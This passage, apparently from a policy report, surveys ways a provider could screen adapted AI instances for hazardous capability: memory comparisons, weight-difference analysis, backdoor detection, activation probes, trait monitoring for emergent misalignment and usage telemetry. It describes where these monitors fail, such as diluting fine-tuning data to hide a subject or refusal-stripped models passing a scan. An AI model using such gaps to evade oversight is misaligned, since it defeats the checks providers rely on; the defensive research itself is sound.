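In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply the comparison to individual entries. Before storing a lesson, they test the agent with and without it on tasks where it should help, on similar-looking tasks where it might mislead, and on tasks the agent already solves. They keep the lesson only if it helps enough and does little damage. A provider looking for hazards should care most about the tasks where the lesson should help, because a lesson that helps with intrusions is dangerous even if it makes the agent worse at everything else.

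*EngramBench* (2026) warns that an agent may score well because its memory contains the solutions, so it uses test tasks that share skills with earlier tasks but not answers. This is the right test for learning, but for hazards the provider should also check for complete solutions, because a stored recipe for a dangerous task is itself dangerous. The provider should also test with the instance's real memory rather than a history written by evaluators. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents with out-of-date experience succeeded 88 percent of the time when evaluators had written the history and included a step that checked the result, but 46 percent of the time after doing the earlier task themselves.

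A short comparison can detect only large gains. Suppose the provider runs 40 tasks once each way. Memory turns eight failures into successes and four successes into failures, for a gain of 10 points. The standard error is

√((0.20 + 0.10 − 0.10²)/40) ≈ 0.085

or 8.5 points, so the gain could easily be noise. A jump like the one in the Game of 24 would be unmistakable.

Instances with the same weights can share one memory-off run, which nearly halves the cost of the comparison. AISI reports a cost of roughly $10 per cyber attempt, so running 40 tasks with memory on would cost about $400 per instance, or $4 million for a fleet of 10,000. Running 300 full tests at $20,000 each would cost $6 million. A provider could instead classify every memory store and run the comparison only on the 1,000 with the most hazardous content, for about $400,000. The classification would also show which tasks to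 run, since a general set of 40 might never cause the agent to retrieve the one dangerous procedure in its memory.

If a tenant can clear an instance's memory, the provider should judge the instance by the higher of its scores with memory on and off, because clearing the memory restores the base model's ability. A tenant that can restore an earlier version of the memory could also recover an ability that later notes had suppressed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a test of GLM 5.2 after 400 steps would have shown no gain, although an earlier copy of its memory had doubled its accuracy.

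## What can the changed weights reveal before the model is run?

A provider that stores an adapted instance's weights can subtract the base model's weights from them:

ΔW = instance's weights − base model's weights

For a LoRA adapter, the weight change ΔW is the product of two matrices, B and A, which the provider already keeps in a separate file. Calculating ΔW requires no prompts or training data and very little computing. Researchers have used ΔW to predict adapters' scores on an ordinary test with an average error below half a percentage point, although all of those adapters were trained on the same task.

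### How far the weights moved

ΔW contains a matrix of changes for each of the model's weight matrices. The usual measure of a matrix's size is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its ΔW has the rows (3, 4) and (−0.8, 0.6), the size is √(9 + 16 + 0.64 + 0.36), or about 5.1. Reversing every sign keeps the size the same but pushes the layer's output the opposite way, so one of these changes could improve a skill that the other damages.

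The size of the weight change mostly reflects how long an instance has trained. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained 38 adapters for a 3-billion-weight Llama model. Some learned from good answers, and others from human preferences that Paul had reversed so that the model came to favour harmful or unhelpful answers. Size rose with the number of training steps in almost every matrix. But in a pilot with six adapters, size did not separate those trained towards harm from those trained towards unhelpfulness (AUC 0.275). In an earlier trial, the adapter with the most training towards harm was within 4 percent of the harmless adapters' average size, although its behaviour had changed the most.

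Size did predict behaviour within a single kind of training. Among the adapters trained towards harm, the larger ones complied with more harmful requests, with a rank correlation of about 0.99. The amount of fine-tuning is also informative only within a single kind of training.

Comparing the size of weight changes between training methods is harder still. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on written answers changes 85 to 94 percent of a model's weights, while reinforcement learning changes far fewer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares two models, each trained both ways, and finds that the overall change is also substantially smaller after reinforcement learning. A provider that tested the instances with the largest ΔW would therefore tend to skip those trained by reinforcement learning, however much capability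 they had gained. Even within reinforcement learning, *PRISM* (2026) describes runs from different starting points that changed the weights by amounts within 20 percent of each other but led to different performance.

The size of the adapter file is no better as a signal. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, which fixed matrices mapped to changes across a model with 7.6 billion weights. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, compared with 55.2 percent when every weight was trained. The 13 numbers probably made existing ability easier to draw out, since 26 bytes can hold very little new knowledge, but for a provider that still counts as a capability gain.

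### Which way they moved

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into separate effects, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. In the example, the input (0.6, 0.8) makes ΔW add (5, 0) to the layer's output. The input (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to it, makes ΔW add (0, 1). The decomposition is

ΔW = 5 × u₁v₁ᵀ + 1 × u₂v₂ᵀ

where v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (−0.8, 0.6) are the input directions, and u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1) are the output directions. The strengths, 5 and 1, are the singular values. Their squares add up to 26, the square of the matrix's size, so the leading effect accounts for 25/26 of that total, or 96 percent. Reversing the signs of ΔW leaves the singular values at 5 and 1 but turns u₁ into (−1, 0). The directions therefore contain information that both the size and the singular values lack.

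Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute wanted a way to detect, without generating any images, image-model adapters that produce child sexual abuse material (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*). They worked only with harmless adapters, training classifiers on 957 of them to identify which of seven subjects, such as birds or faces, each adapter had learned. Classifiers using the leading output directions of the weight changes had an average AUC of 0.979, compared with 0.959 for the singular values and 0.850 for the size. The researchers had randomised the training settings, and a classifier could not recover those settings from the directions, which suggests that the directions reflect what an adapter learned rather than how it was trained.

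Language models show a similar pattern. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) looked for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase sets off. On three base models, size alone had an AUC of 0.57 to 0.61, while the leading effect's share of the total strength had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83. A detector combining five statistics made no errors on 100 held-out adapters for each base model. Paul's classifier, which relied mainly on directions, also perfectly separated the harmful adapters from the unhelpful ones, but each test group contained only two to five adapters.

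### Predicting accuracy from the adapter file

A program that learns from adapter files has to deal with the fact that different files can describe the same adapter. Suppose B is the column (2, 4) and A is the row (3, 1). Their product has the rows (6, 2) and (12, 4). Halving B and doubling A changes every number in the file but gives the same product, so the instance behaves identically. More generally, for any invertible r × r matrix G, where r is the adapter's rank,

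(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

The same adapter can be saved as infinitely many different files, so a program trained directly on its matrices B and A may learn differences between files that have no effect on the model.

*Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this problem, trained 2,000 adapters for a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion weights. Each adapter was trained on the ARC science questions, leaving out those from a random selection of sources, and the learning rate and other settings varied between adapters. The study then trained small networks to predict each adapter's accuracy on ARC's harder test questions. The table gives the share of the variation in accuracy (R²) that each approach explained on adapters held out from the networks' training.

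| What the network receives | How it handles equivalent files | R² |
|---|---|---|
| B and A as stored | It doesn't | 0.107 |
| B and A rotated to match a template | Removes rotations, but not other changes | 0.965 |
| Singular values of BA | Same for every equivalent file, but directions are lost | 0.983 |
| BA multiplied out | Same for every equivalent file, but slow for large models | 0.981 |
| GL-net | Shrinks B and A, then multiplies them so that G cancels | 0.987 |

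GL-net did best, but the singular values, which contain no directions, did almost as well. The learning rates varied by a factor of 100, so the networks may mostly have learned to tell weakly trained adapters from well-trained ones. Putterman and colleagues also tried to predict which of 19 question sources each adapter had trained on. The best network was right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Predicting the sources is closer to the problem of a provider looking for instances that have learned virology.

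*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts every file to a standard form before making a prediction. It factors B and the transpose of A into matrices with perpendicular columns and small triangular matrices (a QR decomposition), multiplies the two triangular matrices together, and takes the singular value decomposition of the r × r result. This recovers the singular values and directions of ΔW without multiplying out BA. The conversion took 0.78 milliseconds per matrix, compared with 73 for the direct method. At that speed, a provider could process 10,000 adapters with 56 matrices each in about seven minutes. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, then predicts the score from the singular values and directions.

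To test W2T, Han and colleagues trained 10,000 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions. They varied the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data and the dropout (randomly switching off parts of the adapter during training). They trained the predictor on 8,000 of the adapters and tested it on 1,000.

| Method | Correlation with true accuracy | Average error, in percentage points |
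|---|---|---|
| Simple network on B and A as stored | 0.72 | 1.29 |
| GL-net | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| W2T | 0.99 | 0.32 |

The adapters' scores didn't differ much, which makes the error of 0.32 points less impressive. The reported correlations and errors imply a standard deviation of about 5 points, with most scores closer together than that. Still, a correlation of 0.99 is far above the 0.8 at which a screen would catch most hazardous instances under the normal model. If W2T predicted hazard scores across a mixed fleet equally well, the provider would have an excellent signal.

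### WeightWatch

The methods above need a collection of adapters with known scores. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, developed WeightWatch, a method that needs only one fine-tuned model and its base. They claim that the strongest directions in ΔW correspond to behaviours the model acquired in fine-tuning.

Before anyone runs the model, WeightWatch can decompose ΔW for two matrices in each layer and keep the 20 leading output directions of each, or 40 per layer. It then runs the model on ordinary conversations, measures how closely the internal activations align with each direction, and records the highest and lowest values. It flags a later input if any token's alignment falls outside a recorded range, then widens that range to include the new value.

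False alarms become rarer as ordinary traffic accumulates. If n inputs come from the same source, the latest has at most about a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low in a given direction. For t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the rate is at most about 26 percent after 10,000 conversations and 0.26 percent after a million. A private instance with little traffic would need a large shared set of harmless conversations, which adds to the work of screening it.

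Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models with backdoors that disabled their refusals. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged 93 to 100 percent of the completions that followed a trigger, with false alarms below 1 percent. In the ninth it flagged 67 percent, probably because the triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations. It did much better with a different set of triggers.

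They also tested three models whose developers had used fine-tuning to suppress particular topics, a process called unlearning.

| Suppressed topic | Completions on that topic flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| Hazardous biology and cyber knowledge | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Harmful content in general | 95.42% | 0.90% |

The lowest rate is for the topic closest to what a hazard screen covers. The three models also differ in unlearning method, which may explain the difference in rates as much as the topic does. In addition, these models were trained to suppress knowledge, while a provider is looking for instances that have gained it.

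The provider could use an input monitor to screen instances by putting 20 hazardous questions to each instance and flagging it if at least two set off the monitor. If the monitor's detection rate is 36 percent per question and its errors are independent, this would catch more than 99 percent of the instances with the relevant change. But errors on 20 questions about the same topic are unlikely to be independent, and the false-alarm rate could be much higher on hazardous questions than on ordinary conversations.

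WeightWatch can also help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and had another model describe the ones that lined up most strongly with each direction. For Alibaba's Qwen, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for the other models. When tested on 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half of its answers, compared with 26 and 6 percent for the others. Mathematics made up 5 to 8 percent of the fine-tuning data for OLMo, another of the models, but only 1.5 percent of its directions, and OLMo was still poor at mathematics. This is weak but encouraging evidence that the directions reflect what a model learned rather than what its data contained.

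### From science questions to hazardous capability

Han and colleagues tested prediction on one task, one base model and one adapter layout, so the training data contained thousands of adapters similar to each test adapter. A provider's adapters vary far more. Han and colleagues partly tested the effect of changing the task by using their ARC-Easy network to find adapters trained for other tasks. It scored 99 out of 100 on ARC-Challenge, which has similar questions, but 25 on the GSM8K mathematics problems, where a plain comparison of the raw weights scored 33.

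Narrow content is also hard to detect. In another experiment, Han and colleagues trained each of 20,000 adapters on a single short text and tried to identify the text's emotions from the adapter's weights, but achieved an AUC of only 0.61. If a hazardous instance differs from a harmless one by a single procedure among 25,000 training examples, its ΔW may contain little usable evidence of the difference.

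A hazardous-capability version of W2T would need many adapters scored on the full test. Scoring 10,000 adapters that way would take as much work as testing the entire fleet. It would be more realistic to score most of them with a short hazard benchmark and give the full test to a small sample. The adapters should cover many kinds of tenant data and training methods, and include enough hazardous ones to estimate the predictor's sensitivity. When the provider tests the predictor, it should also hold out whole kinds of data and whole training methods, because a random split would repeat the weakness of the ARC-Easy experiment.

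The scores would also have to account for refusals. Paul's classifier had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance across 24 adapters, but compliance can rise because a model refuses less often, without any gain in capability.

A detector can fail completely on adapters made by an unfamiliar training method. Paul trained a classifier on adapters made with reversed preferences and tested it on adapters made by inserting directions into the weights. The classifier rated all of the inserted adapters as safer than every adapter of the kind it had trained on, for an AUC of 0.00. The inserted adapters also produced incoherent text, so this result may be weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on other methods that produce working adapters.

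Africa and colleagues' approach could reduce the need for dangerous training data. They trained their detector on the apparent age of people in harmless synthetic pictures, as a lawful stand-in for the material they wanted to find. It made no confident false identifications on 627 unrelated adapters. With 95 percent confidence, that puts the false-alarm rate below about 0.5 percent, or 50 false alarms in a fleet of 10,000 instances, if the fleet resembles those adapters. A provider could similarly build a detector using adapters trained on harmless virology and ordinary network administration. However, Africa and colleagues tested only harmless stand-ins, each adapter had a single subject, and every base model needed its own detector. They could also label the adapters without testing them, because they knew what each had trained on. A detector built this way would find instances trained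 on virology, but the provider would still need the full test to learn how much capability those instances had gained.

### Where weights are missing or unchanged

All of these methods require access to the weights, which a provider has for the instances it hosts but an outside evaluator who can only send prompts does not. The screener also needs the original weights to calculate ΔW. Cursor can do this for Composer 2.5 because the underlying Kimi model is open. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried WeightWatch on fine-tuned weights without subtracting the original weights, the results ranged from perfect detection to almost random.

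For models that keep training, the provider could measure ΔW from the last version given the full test to see what has changed since then. But Han and colleagues' method doesn't yet cover merged or combined adapters, and Composer's training changes all the weights rather than adding an adapter.

An instance that learns only through memory, as GPT-4o did with the Game of 24, has a ΔW of zero, the same as an instance that has learned nothing. A ΔW of zero doesn't show whether an instance with a memory store has learned anything, so the provider should screen the store itself.

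## What can a model's internal activations reveal about new capability?

A provider has to run the instance to measure its activations, but the instance only has to read prompts, which takes much less computing than writing long answers. Activations depend on the context as well as the weights. An instance that learned only through memory has a ΔW of zero, but its activations can still differ from its base model's if the memory software retrieves the relevant notes.

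Researchers have used activations to work out what a model was trained on, how it tends to behave, and which questions it will answer correctly. Only the last comes close to measuring capability.

### Two ways to use activations

A model with 7 to 9 billion weights computes about 4,000 numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. A provider can use them to predict how often a model will answer a question correctly. The model attempts each training question several times, and the provider trains a probe to predict the success rate from the activations at the end of the question. The provider trains the probe only once. For each new instance, it runs the instance on a set of questions without generating answers and averages the probe's predictions.

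The other way is to give the same prompts to the base model and the adapted instance and subtract one set of activations from the other:

δ = adapted instance's activations − base model's activations

Suppose a layer has only two activations. On one prompt, they are (2, 1) in the base model and (2.5, 3) in the instance, so the difference δ is (0.5, 2). Averaging δ over many prompts cancels most of the prompt-specific differences and leaves the change that the adaptation made across all of them.

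Researchers can make this comparison without knowing the correct answers, but they have to interpret the difference, either by translating δ into words or by measuring how far it extends along a direction they already understand. If (0, 1) is the direction for flattery, the instance has moved 2 units towards flattery.

### Predicting correct answers

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes to track a model's progress during training by predicting its success rate on individual questions in mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and programming. They worked mainly with saved versions ("checkpoints") of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. To create the probes' training labels, they had the model attempt about 29,500 questions eight times each.

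The type of probe mattered a lot. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, had an average AUC of 0.58, while a small transformer that used activations from every layer reached 0.79. When Liu and colleagues trained the transformer probe on an early checkpoint and used it on later ones, its AUC was still about 0.75, although probes can become less accurate as a model changes. Results were similar for Apertus, another open model, and for a larger OLMo 3.

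The trained probe took 0.05 hours per checkpoint, while having the model write out its answers took 0.78 hours. Collecting the labels and training the probe took 8.4 hours, so the probe saves time from the twelfth evaluation onwards. For 10,000 instances, the probe would take about 500 hours and the written answers 7,800 hours.

However, the AUC of 0.75 measures how well the probe ranks questions within one checkpoint, not how well it ranks instances. It is the chance that the probe scores a question the model usually gets right above one it usually gets wrong. A probe could do well at this by learning which questions are hard for any model, but it would then make the same predictions for every instance in the fleet and never detect a gain.

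Liu and colleagues came closer to testing what a provider needs when they damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights.

| Checkpoint | Actual average score | Predicted average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| Slight damage | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| Heavy damage | 29.2% | 45.6% |

The probe ranked the three versions correctly but predicted only about 30 percent of each drop. Its AUC hardly changed and stayed above 0.75 even with heavy damage, so it did not show that the predicted averages were wrong. If the probe underestimates gains to the same degree, an instance that improved by 10 points would appear to improve by 3. A provider could correct for this error if it were constant, but two damaged copies of one model are little evidence that it is. Learning a new skill may also change activations quite differently than random damage does.

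The probes did worse on some of the questions most like those in a hazard test. Probes on an instruction-tuned OLMo 3 had an AUC between 0.53 and 0.66 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Probes also need many labelled questions. When Liu and colleagues used a fifth of the data, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.63 on Python problems, although it held up on general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered set of biology questions had only 868 items, and a provider would have to set some of these aside for testing.

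None of the benchmarks covered hazardous capability or required the long sequences of actions involved in an intrusion. Still, this is the only activation method considered here whose training target is task success.

### Reading the subject of the training data

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used the comparison method to find out what a model had been fine-tuned on. They ran the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, then averaged the differences in middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions.

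They interpreted these averages in two ways. First, they inserted the average difference into the model's processing of a simple prompt and recorded which words the model predicted. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Second, they added a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. With this change, a model trained to love cats wrote about cat coffee when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

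To measure how informative these clues were, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the training objective of each of 33 fine-tuned models. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and a grade of 4 or more required specific details.

| What the agent had | Identified the broad subject | Gave specific details |
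|---|---|---|
| Activation clues, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation clues and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation clues, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

This could help a provider when a tenant uploads a finished adapter or doesn't allow anyone to read its training data. If the biotechnology company trained its instance only on laboratory protocols, the difference would probably point to laboratory work. The provider could then choose suitable hazard questions for that instance.

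The method works because the training data are uniform. If every example is about cake, a model can reduce its error by always making cake-related words more likely, even on unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues removed this constant shift, the models did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two of the three did better on ordinary text.

Minder and colleagues weakened the trace by adding ordinary web text to 40,000 fine-tuning examples. Even 4,000 extra samples reduced it significantly, and with equal amounts of web text and fine-tuning data the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. Some of the models also learned the intended material less well, but this effect was strong in only one of the three. A tenant could therefore hide a narrow subject with little loss of learning, or hide it accidentally by training one instance on protocols, emails and sales reports. Broad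 training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

A clear trace also doesn't show whether the model learned anything useful. Twenty of the 33 models had trained on documents containing false facts, such as incorrect instructions for baking cakes. Training on incorrect virology would presumably leave much the same trace as training on correct virology, but only the correct material could give the model the capability that the provider is worried about.

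### From traits to behaviour

Researchers can choose a trait in advance and measure whether the model has moved towards it, instead of trying to work out what a change in activations means. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a way to do this for character traits, using persona vectors. An automated process takes a description of a trait in ordinary language and produces two groups of activations, one from when the model displays the trait and one from when it doesn't. The persona vector is the average of the first group minus the average of the second. Developers can use it to monitor the trait, or subtract it while the model is running to suppress the trait.

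In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether movement along such directions tracks behaviour. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers used seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, flattery and confidence.

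For each trait, they wrote five instructions telling the model to show it and five telling it to do the opposite, then paired each instruction with 30 questions. The trait's direction was the difference between the two groups' average activations. Every ten steps during fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the model's activations had moved in each of the seven directions. They trained a predictor to estimate the share of misaligned answers from these seven measurements, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers were misaligned.

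The test covered 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs on data that the predictor hadn't seen. Nghiem and colleagues also tried several other signals on the same checkpoints.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One persona vector, for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
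| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Size of the LoRA weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

This AUC compares whole checkpoints, as a provider would compare instances. In a fleet of 10,000, a false-alarm rate of 2.0 percent would produce about 200 false alarms, within the budget of 300 full tests. The persona vector would produce about 2,550. Measuring the weight change separately for each layer greatly reduced that signal's misses, to 17.1 percent, but the seven traits still did much better. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9 percent, so the choice of traits matters.

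Nghiem and colleagues also checked that the monitor wasn't simply detecting fine-tuning. They trained models on the same questions about extreme sports, with dangerous answers in one version and harmless ones in the other. For two of the four models, the harmless training moved the activations at least 65 percent as far as the dangerous training did. The monitor still missed only 6.2 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9 percent of the others.

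The monitor mostly detected misbehaviour as it appeared. Across 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test in 16, earlier in four and later in four.

It was also less accurate when conditions changed. When models were fully fine-tuned instead of trained with LoRA, it missed about 22 percent of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model it hadn't been trained on, it missed all of them, and it still missed 16.4 percent after Nghiem and colleagues retrained it for that model. It also failed on models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning. A provider with one base model avoids the problem of switching between models, but its tenants still use different training methods.

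### Why a trait is not an ability

A trait is something a model tends to do, and an ability is something it can do when it tries. Either can change without the other. A model that learns to give reckless medical advice has not necessarily learned any medicine. The biotechnology company's instance could learn to fix a difficult laboratory step while remaining honest, helpful and harmless, so a monitor for those traits would not flag the change.

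The usual way of finding a trait direction doesn't work for abilities. Researchers can tell a model to be dishonest and record how its activations change, because the model can already behave dishonestly. Telling it to be an expert virologist may give it an expert's tone but can't supply knowledge it lacks, so the resulting direction would measure how much the model acts like a virologist rather than its ability in virology.

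A provider could keep Nghiem and colleagues' design but train the predictor on hazard scores instead of misalignment rates. They calibrated each model's predictor on 156 checkpoints. At $20,000 per full test, labelling that many would cost about $3.1 million and use more than half of the provider's annual budget of 300 full tests. The predictor would also need different activation directions, since there is little reason to expect honesty or flattery to track skill in virology.

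### Dangerous concepts behind a refusal

If a model refuses every dangerous request, its answers give little information about what it knows. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether two models that refuse equally well can differ internally. They made two versions of an older model, Qwen1.5, at each of three sizes. They gave one version safety training on 1,000 examples. They trained the other on 1,000 harmful answers before giving it the same safety training. Afterwards, both versions complied with fewer than 1 percent of the harmful requests in a standard test.

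Yang and colleagues then translated the models' activations during their answers into lists of the 20 most likely words. A separate model marked the words that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it, without being shown which version had produced each list. For example, "phishing" appeared on the lists from one model's refusal, although neither the request nor the refusal contained the word.

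They also trained both versions on 200 more harmful examples to see how easily their refusals broke down.

| Model size (weights) | Extra dangerous words per list after early harmful training | Extra words about cyber abuse | Later compliance, safety training only | Later compliance, early harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.10 | 18.5% | 25.4% |
| 4 billion | 0.11 | 0.18 | 32.9% | 44.8% |
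| 7 billion | 0.07 | −0.07 | 43.3% | 47.3% |

The versions with a harmful past had more dangerous words on their lists and stopped refusing more readily. A refusal test alone would have missed both differences. But the difference in words was small, about one extra dangerous word in every ten lists, and for cyber abuse it reversed in the largest model. In a fleet with many kinds of adaptation, ordinary differences between tenants could easily hide a difference this small.

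The method also takes a fair amount of compute. Fitting the translation from activations to words took about 131 GPU hours for 18 models, or 7.3 hours each. At that rate, 10,000 models would take 73,000 GPU hours. A provider might avoid most of this by fitting the translation once on the base model. When Yang and colleagues used one translation for both versions, the difference remained at all three model sizes. The provider would still have to use a model to judge the words.

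A dangerous word on the list shows that the model has access to a concept, but not that it can use it. Almost any language model can associate a question about stealing passwords with the word "phishing", but far fewer can run a successful phishing campaign. Yang and colleagues measured whether the models complied after further training, not how useful their help would have been to an attacker.

### Two misleading results from a safety scan

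Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, built a scanner to detect models whose safety training someone has removed or altered. The main measurement uses 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as one about building an explosive device at home and one about building a birdhouse. The scanner finds the direction that best separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, then calculates

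separation = (average position of harmful prompts − average position of harmless prompts) / standard deviation

If the averages are 6 and 2 and the standard deviation within each group is 1, the separation is 4. The scanner passes a model if its separation is above 3.5 and marks it as critical if the separation is below 2. Messenger scanned 14 models and tested whether they complied with 20 harmful requests. The table shows five of the models.

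| Model | Separation | Result | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.67 | Pass | 57% |
| DarkIdol, an "uncensored" Llama | 5.45 | Pass | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 4.66 | Pass | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it with its refusals edited out | 4.54 | Pass | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.39 | Critical | 95% |

DarkIdol passed although it complied with almost everything. Its activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but that separation no longer led it to refuse. Checking other layers didn't catch it. Neither did a second check, which compares the direction itself with that of a trusted original, though this check did catch the edited Gemma model.

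The scanner flagged Mistral, an ordinary instruction-tuned release that nobody is known to have tampered with. The flag was still useful, because the model complied with 95 percent of the harmful requests. A provider that validated a screen against labels such as "instruction-tuned" or "uncensored" would count this flag as an error. It should instead validate the screen against the outcome it cares about, which for hazardous capability is the result of the full test.

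Across all 14 models, separation had a correlation of −0.55 with compliance. Messenger set the thresholds using 13 models and classified the fourteenth, leaving out each model in turn. The scanner matched the expected category 71 percent of the time. The choice of prompts added a lot of uncertainty. In 62 percent of the measurements, the margin of error included the passing threshold of 3.5.

The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds per model, so a fleet of 10,000 would need at most about 111 GPU hours. Asking the 20 harmful questions directly took two to three minutes per model, or at most 500 hours for the fleet, and would have exposed DarkIdol. Direct questioning is therefore practical for a provider that wants to know whether its instances still refuse. The scan can't replace it, as DarkIdol shows, but may help with instances that have learned to refuse familiar test questions.

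### Subject matter, willingness and ability

| Method | What it mainly detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences on unrelated text | Subject matter | Narrow material mixed with other data |
| Persona vectors and trait monitoring | Willingness to behave badly | Skill gained without a change in character |
| Messenger's scanner | Whether the model separates harmful from harmless requests, a rough sign of willingness | Models that recognise harm but comply anyway |
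| DANGERLENS | Access to dangerous concepts, and perhaps how easily refusals break down | Whether the model can use those concepts |
| Liu and colleagues' probe | Ability to answer particular questions | The full size of a change, and possibly new kinds of skill |

Only the last method could serve as a direct signal of capability gain, and nobody appears to have tested it on hazardous capability in adapted instances. A provider could train such a probe on hazard questions, then subtract the base model's average predicted success from each adapted instance's.

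The provider should collect the training labels from a version of the model without refusals, so that the probe doesn't count lost refusals as skill. The training set should also include adapted instances with known gains, so that the probe can't succeed just by learning which questions are hard. For instances with memory, the software should add the retrieved notes to each question before the provider records the activations.

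A probe is more worthwhile when the model's answers are long. It saves almost no time on multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single letter, because the provider can just record the letter. Liu and colleagues' probe was about 16 times faster than ordinary testing for the raw OLMo 3 model, 61 times faster for the instruction-tuned version and 232 times faster for the version that reasons at length before answering.

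## Can records of how a model is used show where hazardous capability is growing?

Usage telemetry is a provider's record of what people do with its models. It includes the topics of the work, tool calls (the times a model runs a program or searches a database), task length, success and retry rates, and flags from safety classifiers, which are models that mark requests as possibly harmful. For a fleet, the provider would group these records by tenant. Suppose the biotechnology company's instance has changed as follows.

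| Record | At the last full test | This month |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Share about virus engineering | 0.5% | 2% |
| Tool calls per task | 12 | 19 |
| Share of tasks that would take a person a full day | 20% | 70% |
| Share judged successful | 72% | 69% |
| Share with a retry | 20% | 24% |
| Safety flags per 1,000 tasks | 3 | 11 |

The instance may have become better at virology, or the company may have started a virus project. AI companies have published several large usage studies, but none of those described below compares telemetry with full-test results, so the evidence that telemetry could serve as a signal is indirect.

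### Measuring topics without reading conversations

Tenants' conversations contain trade secrets and personal details, and a provider may not want its staff to read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to measure topics without human readers. It works in four steps:

1. Summarise: a model reads each conversation and briefly describes the task, leaving out names and other identifying details.
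2. Cluster: Clio converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. Label: another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones.
4. Suppress small groups: Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model then checks the remaining labels and removes groups whose labels contain private information.

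Clio put 94 percent of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics in the right broad category. For a rare topic such as virus engineering, even a small error rate could make most tasks under that label false alarms. A screen for rare hazardous instances has the same problem. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, a provider could process 1,000 conversations from each of 10,000 instances for about $4,900, although long agent sessions would cost more.

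The suppression step also conflicts with screening a fleet, because a group made up of one tenant's conversations is what the provider wants to see. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it never analyses a specific customer's behaviour, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*. Its safety investigations, by contrast, keep the small groups, skip the final privacy check and can link results to accounts, but only a few authorised staff can see the results. A fleet screen would need similar access. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio, which finds patterns across many conversations, is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

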